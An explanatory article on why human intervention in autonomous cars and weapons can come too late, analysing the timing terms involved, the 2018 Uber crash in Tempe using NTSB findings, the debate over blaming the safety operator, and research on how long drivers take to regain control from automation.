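# When human intervention comes too late in autonomous vehicles and weapons

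## Why an intervention can come too late

Autonomous vehicles and weapons use data from sensors such as cameras and radar to identify objects and predict where they will go next, then steer, brake or fire accordingly. Sometimes the software makes a misprediction, meaning that it mistakes what an object is or what it will do next. Many of these machines have a person in the driving seat, at a console or connected by radio to correct such errors. That person can prevent an injury only if the correction takes effect before the crash or strike. A safety driver was at the wheel when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, but the correction came too late.

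A less serious crash shows how a misprediction can delay braking. On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of a San Francisco city bus made of two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, traced the crash to a few seconds of wrong predictions. The car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section stayed in view of the sensors but blocked their view of the front one, and then the bus slowed down. The software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and the rear would follow, so it braked too late. The car hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to the trade publication The Robot Report, and Reuters' *GM's Cruise recalls 300 self-driving vehicles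 to update software after bus crash* (2023) reported that nobody was hurt.

Such errors still occur. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because the software may let a vehicle "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026), which suggests that it detects something ahead but misjudges it. A June notice covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that may enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). In July the robotaxi company Zoox reported that its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026).

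### Who is there to correct the error

How much a person can do about a misprediction depends on what the machine does while the person decides. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank CNAS, classifies human control on this basis.

A person is in the loop if the machine waits for their approval before each action. One example is the American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortar rounds. Its radars find and track the incoming round, and its software marks off no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. The gun fires only after an operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button. If the software misidentifies a target, the mistake does no harm as long as the operator catches it before pressing the button. But the incoming round keeps falling during the check, so waiting leaves less time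 to shoot it down.

A person is on the loop if the machine acts unless somebody stops it. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems similar to C-RAM that can operate this way. The operator watches and can veto, but the weapon does not need approval to fire.

When humans are out of the loop, no one can affect the action once it has begun. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a small flying munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars for more than two and a half hours and dives into one when it finds it. Operators may have no way of calling it back. Under the US Defense Department's definition, an autonomous weapon system is one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adopts this definition. It covers weapons with a human either on or out of the loop, so a weapon can be called autonomous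 whether or not anyone can still step in.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Late intervention is chiefly a problem at the middle levels. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises throughout. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives traffic jam assist as an example and adds that the driver must be ready to take control with or without warning.

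At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the car signals for help. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a driver who watches videos until the car meets a situation beyond its limits and issues a takeover request, the signal to resume control. The driver gets some time to prepare before taking over, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) notes. At Level 4 the vehicle needs no driver within set conditions and never relies on one as a fallback; the Cruise taxi was a Level 4 vehicle. The two levels overlap slightly, because the 2021 revision allows for some automatic fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at Level 4, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

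In Scharre's terms, the Level 2 driver is on the loop. The Level 3 driver doesn't fit any of his categories well, because that driver is free to ignore the road but obliged to return to it. Neither scale measures what people actually do. SAE International defines each level by the role the design assigns to the driver. In its own example, a person who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, so a car can qualify as Level 2 even when nobody is watching the road.

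### What has to fit into the time available

Start a clock at the instant the system makes its error, and let T be the time from then until the harm. T is the time available. An intervention prevents the harm if

d + h + l + c ≤ T

where d is the delay before the error shows at all, h is the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, and l is latency, the delay that sensors, computers and communication links add. The last term, c, is the head start that the correction itself needs, because brakes take time to slow a car and a missile takes time to turn. The latest effective moment follows directly: it is T − c, the last instant at which a correction can begin to work on the machine and still prevent the harm. A person who acts through a slow link has to act earlier than that.

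The delay d is easy to overlook because accounts of reaction time usually start from a visible event, and a misprediction often produces none at first. While the Cruise software was treating a slowing bus as a moving one, the car drove exactly as it would have behind a bus that really was moving. A supervisor in the seat could have noticed the error only when the car failed to start braking on time, and by then part of T had passed.

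A 1999 air strike over Serbia illustrates every term of the sum, in a case where the crew intervened in time. Pietrucha (2015), one of the airmen who reviewed the tape, describes it in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*. Two F-15E aircraft had orders to destroy a mobile radar with a missile that an officer in the aircraft steers using the picture from a camera in the missile's nose. The crew launched it at coordinates from headquarters, and the picture was too poor to show what stood there until 12 seconds before impact. Then the crew made out a tower, recognised the building as a church, looked around for the radar and decided to abort. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the missile towards an empty field several hundred metres away.

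The timing problem here is the same as for a misprediction, although this was not strictly one, because the wrong coordinates were a human mistake and the officer was flying the missile by hand. The error was present at launch, but nothing could reveal it until the last 12 seconds. The crew spent nine of those seconds thinking, which left three for the missile to turn. Pietrucha also gives the lag on the link to a remotely piloted aircraft as up to three seconds. With a three-second lag and the same nine seconds of thought, the command would have reached the missile as it struck. He tells the story to argue that combat aircraft need crews on board. One success doesn't show how often crews manage this, but it does show how little time a successful intervention can have to spare.

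The human share, h, includes the time it takes to find the right response as well as the time it takes to react. Scharre recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where automatic safety systems and operators had all responded within 13 seconds. The operators knew at once that something was wrong, but they took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure-release valve had stuck open. Some of what they did in the meantime was a mistake in hindsight. The pilots of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they went on misreading the aircraft until it stalled and fell. A fast response counts towards the condition only if it is the right one. Operators may have hours to work that out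 at a reactor, but a driver in traffic has a few seconds.

In research on Level 3 cars, takeover time is the time a driver needs to resume control after a request or a critical event. Measured values vary a great deal between drivers and situations. The time budget is the time between the system's takeover request and the point where the system can no longer handle the situation. Liang and colleagues subtract takeover time from the time budget and call the remainder the takeover buffer. If the buffer is negative, the driver takes over too late.

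This measure is useful, but it leaves out two terms of the condition. It counts time from the takeover request, and a system that does not detect its own misprediction makes no request. The driver then gets no budget and has to discover the problem unaided. The measure also stops counting too early. Liang and colleagues treat takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually set at a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10 per cent of its travel. At that point the car has hardly begun to slow. If the budget runs out at the obstacle itself, the buffer has to be at least as long as c to avoid a collision, so a buffer slightly above zero is too short.

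### Sixty metres at 50 km/h

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. Its software has just classified the obstacle as harmless, so the car holds its speed. When applied, the brakes slow it at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that the brakes reach full force immediately and that the car has no room to swerve.

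Without any correction, the car reaches the obstacle after 60 / 13.9 = 4.3 seconds, so T is 4.3 seconds. The car needs v²/2a = 13.8 metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. Braking must therefore begin before the car has covered the other 46.2 metres, so the latest effective moment is at 3.3 seconds. The head start c is v/2a, or one second. The car takes two seconds to stop, but c is shorter because braking also delays the car's arrival at the obstacle.

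| Braking starts after | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 3.3 s | 0 (stops about 0.4 m short) |
| 3.4 s | 13 km/h |
| 3.5 s | 21 km/h |
| 4.0 s | 41 km/h |
| never | 50 km/h |

In this table, a delay of up to 3.3 seconds still avoids a collision. Braking less than two tenths of a second after that limit means a collision at 21 km/h, and another half-second of delay adds only 20 km/h more. Impact speed rises fastest just past the limit because it equals √(2avx), where a is the braking deceleration, v is the car's original speed and x is how late the braking starts. Collision energy rises steadily, by about a tenth of the car's original energy for each tenth of a second past the limit. A person reacting to a surprise has no way to tell where the limit lies.

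Now suppose a person has to do the braking. For the first 1.2 seconds nothing looks wrong, because an attentive driver would not expect the car to be braking yet. The driver then needs 1.8 seconds, which is not unusually slow, to notice, understand, decide and press the pedal. Braking starts at 3.0 seconds and the car stops about 4.5 metres short of the obstacle. If an equally quick person does the same task from a remote control room, with half a second of latency, the car hits the obstacle at 21 km/h. If the driver in the seat is instead looking at a phone for one extra second, the car hits it at 41 km/h.

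At higher speed, a car arrives sooner and needs more distance to stop, so there is less time to intervene. At 100 km/h, with the same 60 metres and the same brakes, the car would arrive in 2.2 seconds and need 55 metres to stop. The driver would have to brake in less than 0.2 seconds, which no driver could do. Scharre similarly writes that the ability to grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic, particularly for someone who is not paying attention, "is merely the illusion of control". He allows that a wheel and a brake pedal can add real safety in a slow car with an attentive supervisor, and the two calculations support this.

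### Harm that happens once and harm that accumulates

A collision happens once. Braking after the latest effective moment can make it milder, but a correction that begins after the impact prevents nothing. Other harms continue until somebody regains control. A weapon that has mistaken friendly vehicles for enemy ones may keep firing at them one after another for as long as it has ammunition and targets. Each strike has its own latest effective moment, so an operator who is too late to prevent the first can still prevent later ones.

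In his argument about operational risk, Scharre asks how much damage a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it, and calls that amount its damage potential. It depends on how dangerous the task is, where the system performs it, and how much time passes between failure and correction. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. The number of wrong strikes is roughly the rate of fire multiplied by the time until humans regain control, up to the number of rounds the weapon carries. A hypothetical launcher that holds 16 missiles and fires one every ten seconds would fire about three by mistake if its crew stopped it after half a minute, and all 16 if they took three minutes.

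To isolate the effect of human control, he compares four weapons that attack radars and supposes that they all share the same faulty recognition software. The HARM is a homing missile that a pilot launches at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and looks at a narrow area, so the fault matters only if a wrong object happens to be there, and the pilot can decline to launch another. The Harpy can search a wide area for hours and find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. If the fault appeared in a drone that asks a remote controller to approve each target, the drone would waste perhaps one missile before the controller stopped approving. Without the controller, the same drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles.

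In Scharre's account, the controller adds slack to the system. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems and found that failures turn into disasters when one leads straight to the next and nobody has time to react. Having to approve each target puts a pause between strikes, much as a circuit breaker halts trading on a falling stock market. A veto gives weaker protection. Scharre warns that a system with a human on the loop can still do great damage if it works much faster than its operator can react. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* cites the same danger, friendly-fire losses that mount faster than people can intervene, as a reason militaries keep humans in the chain of decision.

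This argument is based on the weapons' design, not on accident records, and both drones in the comparison were hypothetical when Scharre wrote. He also concedes that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, and risk depends on how often a weapon fails as well as how badly. He replies that rare failures add up. A weapon that is safe 9,999 times in 10,000 could still cause hundreds of friendly-fire incidents in a campaign with millions of encounters. But so could a human-controlled weapon with the same failure rate, so this does not show which is safer on average. Pausing for approval also carries risk, since defenders under a mass rocket attack may die while they wait. Scharre therefore accepts defensive weapons with a human on the loop.

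His case is stronger on the worst outcome than on the average one, and strongest on errors that many machines share. People err in different ways, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time, but copies of one program can. The Cruise recall is a civilian example. The company estimated that all 300 of its vehicles had the fault, and any of them could have repeated the crash until a software update reached the fleet two days later. None did, and Cruise described the circumstances as rare.

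This kind of time pressure exists only where an action cannot be undone. Scharre's everyday comparison is a household thermostat, which runs unsupervised while the owner is out. If it misjudges the temperature, the owner can come home eight hours later to a cold house, turn the dial, and have it warm again within an hour. Similarly, a driverless car that mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a solid object and stops on an empty street can drive on a moment later. But if it mistakes a solid object for a bag, the error has to be corrected by the latest effective moment. The surroundings also matter, because in a hard frost the same thermostat error can burst the pipes if the owner gets home too late.

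## How a prediction error used up the time in the Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe at a spot with no crosswalk. Experimental software from Uber's self-driving division had been driving the car for 19 minutes. A vehicle operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat. She was on the loop and could take control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating.

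The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recordings from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go. Radar detected her first, and the later classifications came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

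| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
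| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; emergency recognised |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | operator starts to steer |

The speed falls in the last rows because the car was slowing for an intersection where its route turned right, not because it was reacting to Herzberg. It hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

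### Why the software kept starting again

Uber's software detected an object, classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown, and then gave it a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, got the goal of driving along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been, to predict the paths it might take. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the car would slow down or steer around the object.

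Whenever an object's classification changed, as Herzberg's did repeatedly, the software discarded its tracking history and handled it as a new object. Without that history, the software had no direction for Herzberg, so after most of these changes it predicted that she would stay where she was. The class "other" made this worse because the software gave unknown objects no goal, treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

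The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed speed to predict that they would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. According to the NTSB's analysis, the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* took the limitation more broadly, to mean that the car could not recognise pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk.

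Losing the tracking history explains only part of the error. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the classification stayed at "bicycle", so the software had up to a second of continuous tracking. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The software apparently gave more weight to the goal it had assumed for the bicycle than to the sideways movement its sensors were recording. The lane widths and positions in the investigation imply that Herzberg covered about nine metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact, a brisk and fairly steady walk. A straight line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane.

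At 1.5 seconds she was partly in that lane, and the software planned to pass her on the right. This would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. Three tenths of a second later the plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

By then, 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds after the first detection had passed. The sensors had reported no fault, and the car had been tracking something at Herzberg's position throughout. For the software, d, the delay before the error showed, took up nearly four fifths of the available time. An operator watching the road did not have to wait for the software to detect its error.

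### The one-second wait

The car still did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which braking force builds up) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back any braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber called this action suppression.

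Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make the car swerve or brake violently. The worry was reasonable for an unfinished system, since automatic braking can come too readily or too late. Other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB did not attribute those collisions to false alarms. The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing braking could make technical sense, but they objected to doing so in a car that had so little else to prevent a collision.

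The car did not alert the operator when action suppression began. Uber relied on her to see the danger herself while the software, which had already detected it, held back the brakes. According to the recorded data, the alert came when suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car less than four metres from Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum reported instead that the alert came when suppression began.

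After the wait, the car would brake as hard as the two limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. Detecting the danger slightly too late could therefore mean that the car hardly braked at all. In Tempe, the software called for the alert and gradual slowdown, but it is unclear whether the slowdown began before the operator touched the wheel.

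### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have done

A rough, idealised calculation shows how much difference the wait made. It uses the NTSB's figures but is not the agency's own. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and, based on the recorded speeds, was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The calculation assumes that the car began to brake at that instant and that Herzberg's position on the road stayed the same.

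Tempe police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. At that rate it would have stopped after 20.7 metres, about 1.6 metres short of the pedestrian. That margin is too small to rely on, because the timeline is accurate to a tenth of a second at best and the car covered almost two metres in that interval.

Uber's software did not allow such hard braking. At its limit of 7 m/s², the speed at impact would have been √(v² − 2ax), or about 17 mph, where x is the 22.3 metres available. That figure assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² at once, which the jerk limit prevented. If braking starts from zero and builds up at 5 m/s³, the car's speed after t seconds is v − 2.5t² and the distance it has covered is vt − 5t³/6. It reaches Herzberg after 1.23 seconds, at about 35 mph.

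| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| 9.0 m/s² at once (the road's limit) | stops about 1.6 m short |
| 7 m/s² at once | impact at about 17 mph |
| up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | impact at about 35 mph |
| none (the actual crash) | impact at 39 mph |

The last calculation slightly understates how much the software could have slowed the car, because the car was already slowing gently for its turn. Adding the jerk-limited braking to that deceleration would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph. Herzberg was also still walking, so a slower car would have given her slightly longer to get clear. Even so, removing action suppression but keeping the other limits would have reduced the impact speed by only 4 to 9 mph.

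The last moment when braking could stop the car in time depends on how hard the car is allowed to brake. With the full grip of the road, that moment came about 1.1 seconds before impact, just after the software recognised the emergency. Under Uber's own limits, braking had to begin about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane. By the time it recognised the emergency, it was about a second too late to stop the car within those limits. The wrong prediction had used up far more time than the wait that followed it.

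### What the companies' simulations found

The Volvo came with its own system that could warn the driver about a pedestrian and brake automatically. Uber had set this system to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

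Volvo simulated how its warning and braking system would have responded in 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17 versions, the car did not have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

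These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also at the edge of the system's speed range, since Volvo designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph. But a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the results some independent support. Thatcham drove a standard car of the same model toward a dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe crash. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

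Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. By then the company had changed the program to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal. The new version classified Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before it. According to Uber, the car would not have hit her.

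Uber tested the revised software on the same accident that had prompted the revision, so the simulation can't show how it would have handled a different pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version also contained other changes. The simulation does suggest that the sensors had collected enough information early enough for a gentle stop. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. In the calculation above, the higher jerk limit alone would reduce the impact speed from 35 mph to about 23 mph.

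### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB nevertheless determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. A camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put something at the start of the trip, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road on an earlier lap. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip.

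She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route and let her log unusual events. The tablet's data contradict this. It showed nothing that needed a response, and she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

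An attentive person might have done better than the automated system. At the first radar detection, the car was still in a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. It came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was 74 metres ahead and just entering the lane to its left. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. Police repeated the approach four nights later, and an officer at the wheel could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres. That officer was driving at 5 mph and expected to see somebody, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally have seen her. The dashcam video understates it. Herzberg appears only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site found that people could see much further than the video shows.

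The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. It rounded these figures to a window of two to four seconds. The agency seems to have subtracted the car's whole stopping time instead of the shorter head start c, a stricter test than necessary. Measured by distance, the latest effective moment to brake was about 1.1 seconds before impact, or 2.8 seconds after the end of the curve.

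Both figures are for a driver, who brakes on seeing somebody in the road. A supervisor first has to judge whether the car will brake by itself, and Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. To brake comfortably, at perhaps 3 m/s², the car would have had to start about 3.3 seconds before reaching Herzberg. An operator who noticed at that point that it wasn't slowing would have had 2.2 seconds left before the latest effective moment to intervene. This supports the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but the margin is smaller than the NTSB's range suggests.

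### Whether the two explanations conflict

These accounts of what caused the crash are compatible, because it took both failures at once. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path, the car would have avoided her even with the operator looking at her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have avoided her despite the software's error. The two failures overlapped almost exactly. The operator was looking down from about 6 seconds to 1 second before impact, and the misprediction lasted from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact.

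Uber's design may have made the operator's distraction likely. The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Experiments had shown long before 2018 that people are poor at watching reliable machines, and Uber had evidence from its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though supervisors rarely checked the camera footage and mostly did so after somebody had reported a problem.

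Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A second employee could have spotted Herzberg, and the NTSB added that having a second person in the car also reminds the operator to stay attentive. The agency said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency contributed to the crash. It also listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there when drugs had probably impaired her judgement.

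Complacency does not fully explain this operator's conduct, however. Losing attention after an hour of uneventful driving is an ordinary human error, but she chose to start a television programme before the car reached a public road, and the investigators described her longest look away as deliberate. The ranking of "probable cause" above "contributing" factors doesn't follow from the timing, because a correct prediction would have prevented the crash at least as surely as an attentive operator. The ranking doesn't indicate guilt either, because the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of damages suits.

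### Who took the blame

The police and the public looked for someone to blame. Within days, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that the police gave their findings to prosecutors in May 2018. Streetsblog USA's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) said that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber and that the company quickly reached a settlement. IEEE Spectrum wrote that in November 2019, 20 months after the crash, prosecutors were reportedly still considering charges against the operator.

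The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, sees a pattern in this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls operators moral crumple zones when people hold them responsible for outcomes they had only limited control over.

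Elish draws the idea of a moral crumple zone from Three Mile Island and Air France 447. At the reactor, early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had given the operators misleading information about the cooling water. She then applies the idea to Tempe, where coverage moved quickly from the death to the safety driver, especially after video of her looking down appeared on television. Elish questions whether anyone should hold such a job, given how badly people cope when they must suddenly take over from a machine. She doesn't claim that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry had identified the software error before the public heard of it.

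The NTSB's evidence is the most direct challenge to Elish's argument, which depends on the operator having had limited control. The investigators found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to act. In a concurring statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, stressed that the operator knew the rule against using a phone and broke it. Elish relied on the NTSB's preliminary findings, when it was still uncertain whether the operator had been looking at her phone. The final evidence makes the operator a much less sympathetic example than the reactor staff, who were trying to do their jobs with bad instruments.

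The reply holds for the period before about the last second. From then on the operator had almost no control, because the software had recognised the emergency, was holding back the brakes and had not told her. She also had no say in whether the factory braking system stayed on or a colleague sat beside her. An operator can be at fault even when the blame she carries belongs partly to the people who designed her job. Landsberg's statement allows for this, since he also described Uber's decision to remove the second employee as complacency, because the company had come to trust a car that performed well. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

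## How long drivers take to regain control

The Tempe operator looked up about a second before the crash, too late to prevent it. For more than a decade, researchers have measured how long a person who is looking elsewhere needs to take back control of the car. They mostly study Level 3 cars, usually in simulators.

A driver who has been reading looks back at the road first, then puts hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. The driver also has to work out where the other cars are, what the automation cannot handle, and whether to brake or steer. The driver then takes the first deliberate action, and the driving takes some time to settle down. The time up to that first action counts toward h, the human share of the time available.

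These stages overlap, and drivers often put their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get into position hardly varied between situations, probably because grabbing the wheel is largely a reflex response to any alarm.

The usual measure of takeover time is meant to exclude such reflexes, but a startled jerk of the wheel can pass its steering threshold as easily as a deliberate swerve. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe test-track drivers who had been supervising a highly reliable automated car when it approached an obstacle. Six of the 30 drivers in the first experiment steered away from it, and two of them did not know afterwards that they had. Another driver, who had fallen asleep, pressed the accelerator when a test leader asked them to brake.

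A driver can take over on time, by the usual measure, and still be steering unsteadily when the car reaches the hazard. The simulator study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* compared drivers' behaviour at two-second intervals after a takeover. Their steering kept changing measurably until about eight seconds, and their skin conductance, a sign of stress or arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds. According to the paper, drivers in earlier research had an average of six seconds' warning.

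### What the 129 studies show

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher, including responses to critical events as well as to takeover requests. According to Liang and colleagues, the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Each mean covers a group of drivers, so individual times must vary even more.

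Experiments are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. If drivers in one laboratory respond faster than drivers in another, the cause could be the alarm, the traffic or the simulator. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across studies, and fitted a statistical model that combined both approaches.

All three methods gave the same main results. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they were not holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. They were also quicker if they had already taken over in the same experiment, or if a sound or vibration alerted them rather than only a visual signal or no signal.

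A driver with half a minute to spare has little reason to hurry, so a mean takeover time of almost 20 seconds does not show that people need that long. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies and also found that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time available, because they feel less pressure to act.

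Drivers given more time take longer to respond, but they use only part of the extra time. In a 2013 experiment by Gold's team, cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers with a time budget of five seconds took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds took over after 2.89. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting, which left the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre.

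Talking on the phone seems to delay drivers less than holding one. In an experiment by Körber's team, which Liang and colleagues also tabulate, younger drivers in light traffic took an average of 2.58 seconds to regain control with no other task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Medium traffic had a larger effect, raising the time without a conversation to 3.32 seconds. Drivers in heavier traffic have more to check before choosing a lane.

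Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Körber's team found a consistent effect of age, but another experiment in the same table did. After reading in an automated car, older drivers took 4.33 seconds to respond and younger drivers took 3.61. But the standard deviation within each group was about 1.8 seconds, more than twice the gap between the groups, so age would have been a poor predictor of how quickly an individual driver responded.

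The effects of urgency and traffic on takeover time are less settled. A separate review of 51 studies linked urgent takeover requests with times about 37 per cent longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues linked them with shorter times. It also linked heavier traffic with shorter times, whereas Körber found longer ones. The reviews may be measuring different things as "urgency", since a request can sound urgent when the danger is still far away. Liang and colleagues counted 23 factors that influence takeover time, many of them interrelated, and no single experiment can vary them all. The evidence on handheld devices and audible alerts is a safer basis for predictions than any exact percentage for urgency or traffic.

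### How much time the experiments recommend

Although drivers take less than three seconds on average, researchers who tested different time budgets generally recommend more than four or five seconds. The recommended budgets in the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from five to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but Gold's team found that drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. Eriksson and Stanton warned that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real conditions.

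In these studies, Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so the recommended time budgets were more than three times as long as the takeovers. The buffer has to cover the manoeuvre itself and allow for drivers who are slower than average.

An experiment by Li's team tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. Four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions down to the rate the researchers had set in advance. By that standard, a seven-second time budget is barely enough for an average driver, who takes about 2.7 seconds to regain control and has 4.3 left, and it is too short for anyone who takes more than three seconds.

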